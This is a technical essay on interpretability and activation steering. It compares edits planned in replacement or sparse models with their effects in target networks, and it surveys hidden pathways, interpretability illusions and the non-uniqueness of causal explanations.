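The quotation-mark edit used a dense network and a sparse one, each with four layers, and the channel was at the input to the last attention block. As the steering strength increased, the dense network's probability of outputting a single quote after a double-quoted string rose steeply.

The other edit aimed to change the prediction of the token after "True". In Python, a colon follows "while True", but a new line follows "return True". Gao and colleagues trained a second sparse network with bridges to the same dense network and chose a channel at the input to the last MLP. The channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should all end in a colon. They gave the dense network code ending in "return True" and steered it towards "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

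The text of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives no numbers for either increase. Its graphs use logarithmic scales, from 0.01 to 1 for the single quote and from 0.0001 to 1 for the colon. On these scales, a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 looks as large as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so a steep curve does not necessarily mean that the new token became the likely choice. Both graphs also include a comparison labelled "random", but the paper does not explain what was random. Gao and colleagues conclude only that the behaviour is consistent with "at least partially successful editing".

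The results show that an edit from a sparse network can move a dense network's output in the intended direction. The paper does not compare the two networks' responses to the same edit, so the results do not measure how closely the two routes agree. The paper reports the probability of one token in each task and does not test for side effects on other predictions.

Both edits also came late in the network. Only one attention block and one MLP followed the quotation-mark edit, and only one MLP followed the colon edit. Errors in transcoder replacements grew over successive layers, so an edit near the input would be a harder test of the bridges. The colon edit was the weaker of the two, even though less computation followed it. Perhaps the dense network stores part of the information this edit targeted in directions that the chosen channel's row does not cover.

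Two hand-picked channels for one small dense network cannot show how often the method works. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still described its dense-network results as preliminary when ICML accepted it in 2026.

Choosing the channel carries its own risk because it starts from a pruned subcircuit. Drori's 2026 essay *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* largely confirmed that sparse networks have smaller subcircuits, but found that pruning can change what a component does. One unit was negative for female names in the pruned network and positive for male names in the full one. Another unit distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

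Drori also pruned one network 100 times, using sentences in which two named people had opposite genders. When the two had the same gender, the full network chose the right pronoun 81% of the time. Many of the pruned versions almost always got the same-gender sentences wrong, even though they did well on the sentences used for pruning. An edit planned in one of these versions could therefore target a mechanism that even the full sparse network doesn't use. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by looking at how their two channels responded to ordinary code as well as to the task prompts.

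### The cost of a sparse network

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense network of similar ability. Modern graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for this work perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. These fast circuits are inefficient for sparse networks, whose tables of weights have a few non-zero values scattered among zeros.

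Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not think this kind of sparse network can ever catch up. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the network interpretable. In a forum post, leogao (2025), the paper's lead author, writes that the main aim is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and that explaining existing dense models is secondary.

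Training a bridged sparse network only on a narrow set of important texts would take less compute. Gao and colleagues suggest texts involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Such a network might help someone plan edits to those behaviours, but its predictions could fail on other texts, including those where the edit has side effects.

Nobody appears to have published a larger version of the bridge experiment by October 2026, but researchers have looked for other ways to obtain sparse networks. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained network's attention sparse through further training. For GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original's by about 40–50%. The paper treats this as acceptable because it aims for a simpler network that performs well, not one that preserves the original's mechanisms. But the low overlap is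 a serious drawback for planning edits to the original, because more than half of a circuit may have no direct counterpart there.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that training sparse models or auxiliary sparse representations takes a lot of extra computation and may reduce fidelity to the original network. They decompose the weights instead.

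### Losses without edits

None of the bridge losses involves an edit. The hybrid runs move activations from one network to the other, but those activations always come from unedited runs. Training therefore did nothing directly to make edits carry over correctly, which makes the successful edits a real test.

Suppose two sparse channels, *z*₁ and *z*₂, always have the same value on ordinary text, and a dense activation *x* is always twice that value. The decoder estimates *x* as *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂. Any two weights that add up to 2 give a perfect translation:

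| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Error on unedited runs | Change in *x* when an edit raises *z*₁ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These decoders also behave identically in the hybrid runs, because they all pass the same value of *x* to the dense network. But editing *z*₁ alone has its full effect with the first decoder, half the effect with the second, and none with the third. Although sparse training discourages exact duplicates, two channels may agree on nearly all the training text, as channels for "this line begins with *while*" and "this line needs a colon" might. The losses then barely constrain how the decoder divides the effect between them.

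### Training on the edits themselves

Several years before the bridge experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks on edits. Their 2022 paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced *interchange intervention training*, which uses the same kind of swap as distributed alignment search. It fixes a variable's location in advance and changes the network, whereas distributed alignment search learns the location and leaves the network unchanged.

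The researcher writes an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a group of activations. The algorithm's output after a swap is again the correct answer, but gradient descent now adjusts the network's weights instead of a rotation. Training usually combines examples with swaps and ordinary ones.

In one task, the input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should output. Suppose this "pointer" selects the top right in the base grid and the bottom left in the source grid. When the source's pointer replaces the base's, the network should output the bottom-left digit of the base grid. To get such examples right, it has to learn to store the pointer in the activations assigned to it.

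Geiger and colleagues tested the method on this task, on a navigation task with language instructions, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method did better than adding extra training examples or training the network to predict the variables as a side task, and the networks it trained followed the intended algorithms more closely.

This makes edits carry over by changing the target network. That is useful for someone who is designing a new network and wants to control it later, but it doesn't explain a network that already exists. The retrained network may solve the task differently from the original.

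Later in 2022, Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced *causal proxy models*, a method that trains the proxy and leaves the target network unchanged. Their target networks predicted a reviewer's overall rating from a restaurant review. People had rewritten some of the reviews to change one aspect, for example to praise the food where the original had complained about it.

The researchers train the proxy to give the same rating as the target network on ordinary reviews. They also run the proxy on a review but replace the activations assigned to "food" with those from another review that praises the food. They train the proxy to then give the rating that the target network gives when the original review is rewritten to praise the food. After training, someone can edit "food" inside the proxy to predict how the target network would respond if the review described the food differently.

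The proxies estimated these effects better than the earlier explanation methods in the comparison, and the best ones predicted ratings about as well as the networks they explained. Wu and colleagues therefore suggested that a proxy could replace the original network.

This training pairs an edit to the proxy's activations with a change to the target network's input text. A good causal proxy model therefore predicts the effect of rewriting the input, but it doesn't show how to change the target's activations. To steer with it, one would have to use the proxy in place of the target. This avoids lifting the edit to the target, but requires a proxy that can do the target's whole task well enough.

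A recent method trains a link between two networks while intervening on the larger one. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns to predict which components of a large model matter for a task from those that matter in a small one. Training partly or fully switches off the other components and favors predictions that preserve the large model's original output. The method therefore learns which components to keep, but not what happens when someone sets one of them to a new value.

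One could train the bridges with a similar loss by editing a random sparse channel, lifting the edit, and penalising any difference between the two networks' outputs. This would help choose between the decoders in the table. But a successful edit would then be weaker evidence that the networks work alike, unless the test involved kinds of edits not used in training.

### A bridging loss at seven billion parameters

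*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* applies the hybrid-run losses to much larger models. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that further training had turned into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. The reasoning model is the target network. Its replacement keeps the target's attention but uses the original model's MLPs, each with a small transcoder beside it:

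target MLP(*x*) ≈ original MLP(*x*) + transcoder(*x*)

The transcoders therefore only have to learn what the further training changed. Each of the 28 layers has 8,192 features, and even the most active version used an average of only about 10 per token in each layer. The target and the replacement represent their activations in the same channels, so the hybrid runs can pass activations directly from one model to the other without an encoder or decoder.

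The replacement's most likely next token differed from the target's on 9.2% of tokens with about 10 active features, and on 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active features. Without the transcoders, it differed on 28.5%.

Another version, trained without the hybrid-run losses, still had activations close to the target's, but its outputs became much less accurate when only some of the layers came from the replacement. Without these losses, the layers can apparently learn to compensate for one another's errors, so they work well together but not individually. This matters for steering because someone who edits one layer needs it to do the same job in both models.

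Unlike these comparisons, another experiment in the paper involves edits. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait". The researchers traced this behavior to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. When they removed these features from the replacement, its responses became less than half as long, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. When they suppressed the same features in the target, its responses also became shorter, with a slight loss of accuracy.

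An edit planned in the replacement therefore had a similar main effect in a seven-billion-parameter target. This is more practical than changing one quotation mark, although the small loss of accuracy shows that the agreement was imperfect. The comparison was also easier than the one between dense and sparse networks, because the replacement shares the target's attention and differs only in its MLPs. Much of the replacement is still as hard to understand as the target, because it keeps the original dense MLPs. The transcoders help with planning edits to what the further training added, but not to abilities the model already had.

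## What happens when the two routes disagree?

The Golden Gate Bridge plan assumed an ideal replacement model. Real replacement models were also tested, on a network small enough that every subcircuit can be listed and tried.

### Two subcircuits that match until someone edits them

The network computes "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two layers of two neurons between the inputs and the output, and each neuron applies tanh. Several subcircuits gave the right output on all four input combinations, and the best candidates were subcircuits 34 and 44.

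Comparing the two replacement models on unedited runs did not settle which was better. With random noise on the inputs, model 34 gave the network's answer more often, but model 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely on one of the four inputs. Stretching the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not show which was better either.

The author then edited individual nodes. For a node inside the subcircuit, the matching edit is the same change to the same node. A node outside it has no counterpart, so the matching edit is "no edit", and the two routes agree only if the network's output stays the same. The author tried both kinds of node, with values that occur on ordinary inputs and with values far outside that range:

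| Edited node | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| inside the subcircuit | 34 follows the network a little more closely than 44 | most subcircuits pass |
| outside the subcircuit | both 34 and 44 pass easily | every subcircuit fails |

Extreme values inside the subcircuit reveal little, probably because tanh is almost flat for large numbers. It maps 3 to 0.995 and 30 to 1.000, so a later neuron gives nearly the same output regardless of the subcircuit's details.

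The failures outside the subcircuit matter more for steering. The nodes that the replacement model leaves out were unimportant only while they stayed within their usual range. A strong edit to one node can push later nodes, including the omitted ones, out of that range.

Averaged over the four tests, number 34 came out ahead, but the author thought the gap too small to decide the matter. A follow-up experiment mixed two runs of the network on different inputs, taking the subcircuit's values from one run and everything else from the other. It produced four scores:

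- *sufficiency*, whether the subcircuit's values are enough to bring back the original answer
- *necessity*, whether changing them destroys that answer
- *completeness*, whether the rest of the network fails to bring back the answer without them
- *independence*, whether the answer survives changes to the rest of the network.

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but number 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence.

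However, "number 34" specifies only which nodes to keep. Those nodes can be connected in several ways, and all of these variants had the same scores. They could still make different predictions about an edit that nobody has tried. This is one tiny network, so it is weak evidence of how often such ties occur in language models, but it had the advantages of a complete list of candidates and a known task, which language models lack.

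### A path that starts up after the edit

The simplest reason for a disagreement is that the target network has a second path to the same output. The duplicate unit in the earlier two-path example was always active, but in a real network the second path may be inactive until someone intervenes on the first.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions evidence of this in language models. McGrath and colleagues had found that removing a component activates some later components that are normally inactive, which can hide the removed component's importance.

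Suppose a behaviour depends on an activation *h* that is always at least 4 when the behaviour occurs, and the network computes the strength of the behaviour as

*y* = *h* + 0.75 × ReLU(4 − *h*)

The last term is a backup that is 0 on every ordinary run, so a replacement model with the rule *y* = *h* matches the network exactly on those runs. If someone sets *h* to 0 to remove the behaviour, the replacement model predicts 0 but the network gives 3. Setting *h* to 6 gives the predicted result because the backup term is still 0.

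The person steering sees a weaker effect than planned, or no effect if the backup compensates fully. They may mistakenly conclude that they chose the wrong component. The example also shows that a control's success in strengthening a behaviour is poor evidence that it can remove that behaviour.

### Activations that no input produces

The edit itself can also cause disagreement. An interchange intervention may combine copied and original values in a way that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a disc in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove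 that enough swaps will produce a point outside almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

They also measured this in language models for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping rotated coordinates. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

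Such a move does no harm if the rest of the network ignores it. For example, a later layer might use only the sign of an activation, in which case an unusual size makes no difference. But it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. It has four activations and puts an input in class A if this score is above 0:

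*s* = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

To turn class B into class A, one adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows what each of the three terms contributes:

| Activations | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A, example 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
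| class A, example 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| class B, example 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B, example 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B, example 1, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| class B, example 2, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works on both examples. On example 2 it uses the first term, as natural class A inputs do. On example 1 it works only through the third term, which is 0 on every natural input. A replacement model without that term would match the network on all four natural examples but would predict that the edit does nothing to example 1. The two routes therefore disagree even though the edit did what the person wanted.

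The example also supports the earlier warning about stored averages. The average of the two class A examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network would not put it in class A.

An edit can also change how the network behaves in situations that nobody has tested. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. They add a third class, C, and a number representing the context, taken from elsewhere in the network. For an unedited class B input, the network outputs C only if the context number is above 1.25. After the edit to example 1, it outputs C whenever that number is above 0.75. If every test uses a context number below 0.75, the edit seems to work perfectly. The replacement model can't reveal the problem, because it leaves out the unit that causes it.

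### A direction that wakes a dormant path

The hidden pathway in the last example was a side effect of a simple calculation. When researchers search for an edit by gradient descent, the search may find hidden pathways because they work. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with three internal activations, which copies its input *x* to its output:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)
*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

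Here *h*₃ follows the input and affects the output. The activation *h*₁ also follows the input but is *disconnected*, because it does not affect the output. The activation *h*₂ is *dormant*, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were nonzero.

Suppose *x* is 1 and we swap in values from a run where *x* is 5. Swapping *h*₃ gives an output of 5, as expected. We can also swap along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The two runs differ along this direction because *h*₁ differs, but the swap spreads the change over both activations. This gives *h* = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is the same as when we swapped *h*₃, even though this swap leaves *h*₃, the activation that normally carries the signal, unchanged.

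Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on which of the two names came first, and that the MLP between these heads and later ones contributes little.

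Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction inside this MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, where 100% means that the model has no preference left on average:

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
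| all of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. The residual stream direction's effect hardly depends on such a part, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction genuine. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

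Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in a larger version of GPT-2. A swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why ROME, which edits facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The researchers show that ROME's edits are roughly equivalent to edits along one direction, which can work by activating a dormant path.

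### Is it an illusion?

Researchers who had developed distributed alignment search disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reproduced the main numbers but interpreted them differently. They considered the search in the MLP a failure because the direction it found changes only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the training may have found only a direction that returns one particular answer.

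The objection about facts is strong, because many directions could force a single answer. The objection about names is weaker. Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence templates, and they argue that several components often contribute to the same task, so removing almost half of a preference is a large effect for a single component. For steering, though, an edit that changes only one answer in 24 is a failure, whatever the reason.

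Wu and colleagues also object to the test itself, which rejects the genuine direction, *h*₃, in the three-activation network. Part of that direction counts as disconnected under the test, because one can raise *h*₃ and lower *h*₂ without changing the output. When they remove this part and repeat the swap from 1 to 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues do not stretch it back to its original length. Stretching it back makes the output 5 and *h*₃ passes, but so does the misleading direction, because the connected part of both directions is the same in this network. Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the genuine one. So the test can't separate the two directions in this example, though it may still be informative in GPT-2, where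 an MLP has many outputs instead of one.

More broadly, they think these directions are facts about how the network represents information, and that calling them illusions is misleading. Makelov and colleagues accept part of this for the small network, where describing the activations in different coordinates would make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. They consider it implausible in GPT-2, where the new coordinates would have to mix activations from separate components.

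### Hidden paths that researchers planted

Much of the dispute arises because nobody knows the true mechanism in GPT-2. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways respond only when later activations leave their range on the test prompts, so the unedited models answer those prompts as before. Switching the pathways off after an edit shows whether the edit relied on them.

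Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For the three kinds of planted pathway that push individual units out of their usual range, 81–100% of the successful edits on this task got most of their effect from the planted pathway. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17–76% in the larger models. A high interchange intervention accuracy can therefore come almost entirely from a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

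This shows what a search does when an easy hidden path exists, but not how often real networks have one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of ordinary methods' successes relied on units outside their usual range. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen barred from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. About 30% of its successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to rely on such units.

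The low figure is only partly reassuring. Among edits that relied on planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of those with units outside their range, but at most 2.6% of those where each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. All the edits were also in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had already considered less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP, so the results do not contradict theirs.

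If an edit works through a dormant path, the person steering has succeeded for a different reason than they believed. This may not matter if they only want the model to give a certain answer on prompts like the ones they tested. It does matter if they use the replacement model to predict something else, such as the effect of a second edit, because the replacement model describes a path that the first edit did not use.

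### A simplified model that fits only familiar inputs

The two routes can also disagree because the replacement model was already wrong before the edit, but only on inputs where nobody had compared it with the original model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to complete strings of brackets, closing each bracket with the right type. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep.

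They then simplified how the second attention layer chooses which earlier bracket to look at. Attention does this by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. One simplification kept only the few directions along which these lists varied most in a sample of training strings. With four directions, the simplified model agreed almost perfectly with the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still closed nearly all brackets correctly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

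Another simplification put all of the attention on the top-weighted bracket instead of spreading it over several. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A replacement model can therefore make the target network look less or more capable than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict computer code one character at a time. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The gaps varied with the kind of prediction and may be larger where the model has to use one feature precisely, as when matching brackets.

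Training also affected this problem in the "exclusive or" network. The version described above was trained on noisy data. When the network was trained without noise, its best subcircuits still agreed with it on the four standard inputs but differed widely on other inputs. Their ranking also depended on the test, as one subcircuit did better with noise and another with stretched inputs.

None of these comparisons involved steering, but they imply a risk for it. Someone can plan an edit that works on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the replacement model may predict a failure that does not happen or miss one that does. A replacement model that is more capable than the target network is more dangerous than one that is less capable, because it predicts that the target will keep behaving well under conditions where it already makes mistakes.

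### Remedies and what they cost

*Enlarging the replacement model* is the natural response to a missing path. Adding the backup term in the example above would make the replacement exact. But someone has to find the path first, and ordinary inputs do not reveal it. Each addition also makes the model harder to follow. In the "exclusive or" network, extreme edits to the omitted nodes broke every subcircuit, so a replacement that survived all such edits might have to include most of the network. A larger replacement also doesn't guarantee that the two routes will agree, as the larger cross-layer transcoders showed.

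*Restricting the allowed edits* keeps the edited activations close to the natural ones that inputs produce. Grant and colleagues add a penalty while learning the rotation for distributed alignment search. The penalty is based on the difference between the edited activations and the average of natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial network, rotations trained with a version of this penalty also worked better on classes outside their training data.

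Using an average as the target may be a weakness. In the earlier example, the average class A activation had a score of 0, so an edit that reached it would fail. Grant and colleagues also caution that staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activations in the layers after the edit. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, with planted pathways that push individual units out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, which seems a small drop. They tried the penalty only on GPT-2. When they barred the search from the genuine directions, nearly all the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

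Such restrictions also rule out some of what people want from steering. No ordinary text makes Claude believe it is a bridge, so an edit with that effect probably has to produce unusual activations.

*Limiting the strength of edits* is easier, because it needs no knowledge of what is natural. It helps when the replacement model is accurate for small changes and gets worse for large ones, but not when the hidden path is the only one that responds. In the network with classes A and B, we can multiply the edit to example 1 by a strength between 0 and 1. The hidden term becomes active at a strength of two-thirds, which is also where the answer changes, so any weaker edit is safe but has no effect.

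A small change at the point of the edit does not prove that the edit is safe either. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that successes through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. They suggest that these hidden pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

*Checking each edit in the target network* catches visible failures, such as a weak effect or an obvious side effect. Comparing the outcome with the replacement model's prediction also reveals some edits that work for the wrong reason, as in example 1. But a check covers only the contexts tested, and Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test them all. They recommend reporting how far edits move activations from their natural range and testing the edits in varied contexts.

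When an edit produces the intended output, it takes more work to find out how. Liu and Chen record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the edited run, holding each of these neurons within its recorded range, and measure how much of the decision disappears. If most of it disappears, the edit probably relied on activity that the network does not normally use.

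This test can be run without knowing the hidden pathway. When individual neurons left their range, it ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones with a score of 0.82–1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For pathways that stayed within range, it scored only 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks for unusual combinations scored 0.73–0.85 in most of those cases, but did no better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

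The test also requires a choice between two clear answers, and many behaviours people want to steer don't involve one. It covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses hidden paths through attention or other parts of the text. Holding neurons within their ranges is itself an edit, and the result can be misleading if later components compensate for it.

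## Does a commuting diagram show that the explanation is right?

Even if the two routes agree on every edit that anyone has tried, the target network may not work in the same way as the replacement model. The state map may perform some of the computation that we attribute to the network, and other replacement models may pass the same tests.

### A state map that computes the answer

Distributed alignment search only lets the state map rotate the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that such maps can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task.

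For example, suppose a network checks whether two inputs are both true, where true is encoded as 1 and false as 0. It sets *h*₁ = *x*₁ and *h*₂ = *x*₂, and outputs True if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.5. A different algorithm uses a variable *E* for whether the inputs are equal, and outputs "*E* and *x*₁". This algorithm gives the right output for all four combinations of inputs, although the network only adds and never checks for equality.

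To match them anyway, we give each pair of activations a code made of two numbers:

| Inputs | Activations (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Code | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | true |
| false, true | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | false |
| true, false | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | false |
| true, true | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | true |

Either number in a code is enough to identify the inputs. We read *E* from the first number, where 1 and 4 mean true and 2 and 3 mean false.

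Suppose the base input is (true, false) and the source is (false, false). Copying *E* from the source makes *E* true, so the algorithm outputs True. In the network, copying the first number of the code turns (3, 3) into (1, 3). No input has this code, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We work out that the algorithm would output True and choose the activations (1, 0.9), whose sum is 1.9, so the network also outputs True.

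There are 12 mixed codes of this kind. Three need a sum above 1.5 and nine need a sum below it, and we can choose a different unused pair of activations for each code. The finished map passes all 16 swaps. No rotation could pass them all, because in the swap above the sum would never exceed about 1.21.

We learn nothing about how the network works from the match, because we ran the algorithm ourselves to fill in the map, and the network only turned a sum of 1.9 into True.

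The theorem extends this trick to large networks under five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in every layer.
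5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that language models with random starting weights almost surely meet the second assumption, ignoring numerical rounding. The last assumption is demanding if taken literally, since few language models are right every time.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Give each of the algorithm's variables in this layer one coordinate, and keep at least one coordinate spare.
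2. Give every set of activations that can reach this layer a code in which each single number identifies the whole set. There are enough real numbers for this because one can list the sets of activations but not the real numbers.
3. Read each variable by looking up its value from its coordinate.
4. When a swap produces a mixed code, use the code to work out the algorithm's output. The spare coordinate supplies the values of earlier variables.
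5. Assign each mixed code to activations that produce this output and that no other code uses. The third assumption guarantees one suitable setting, and small changes to it give infinitely many more.
6. Complete the map for all other activations so that it remains reversible.

The theorem covers swaps of values that an input or an earlier swap can produce. It doesn't guarantee agreement when someone sets a variable to an arbitrary number, as people often do when steering.

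### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps by gradient descent. They used rotations and a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

They first repeated the earlier task with two pairs of objects. With the non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was almost perfect in every layer. With a rotation, it fell substantially in the third layer for the algorithms that check whether pairs match, so the rotation results alone might suggest that the network keeps these variables in its earlier layers. The largest non-linear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights that had never learned the task.

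An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the activations seem to contain this information. So people cannot yet achieve the theorem's "any algorithm" in practice.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once, and the algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. With the non-linear map, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

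The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before, during and after the time the model started learning. Smaller non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later in training, and a rotation came close only once training had finished.

The untrained models do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain their scores. They also fail the full commuting requirement, which includes runs with no edit, because unlike the algorithm, they can't name the right person in those runs. These results show that IIA can be perfect even when the square does not commute. Checking the unedited outputs would reveal this failure, but it would not reveal a lookup map on a network that does solve the task.

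In an untrained model, changing the variable for the order of the names makes the model output the right name. This is successful steering in a narrow sense. But the map must already encode which name is right, so the replacement model has not revealed a control inside the network.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even with very simple maps, more than one explanation may pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this on a network that computes "exclusive or", the same task as in the comparison of subcircuits 34 and 44. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons, so a computer can try every subcircuit.

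In the first search, the researchers ran each subcircuit on its own and kept those that gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each subcircuit by assigning a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron. They accepted an interpretation if the value read from each neuron's activation always matched the value computed by applying its gate to the values of the neurons before it. They found 85 perfect subcircuits with an average of 535.8 accepted interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

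For the second search, the researchers started with two algorithms, both formulas for "exclusive or", and looked for groups of neurons that could serve as the formulas' intermediate variables. They found 159 matches with a perfect IIA, not counting those that a broader match already covered. Both formulas had perfect matches in the same network.

They repeated the searches on many networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. From the smallest size to the largest, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with subcircuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted subcircuit.

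The totals probably overstate how much the explanations differ. Two subcircuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm counts again if it fits a different group of neurons. But the two formulas are different accounts of how the network gets its answer, and we could not tell which is right from a perfect IIA.

Larger networks might have fewer explanations if they use their neurons for more tasks. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid subcircuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count all the explanations for a language model, so the total is unknown.

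### When the evidence cannot choose

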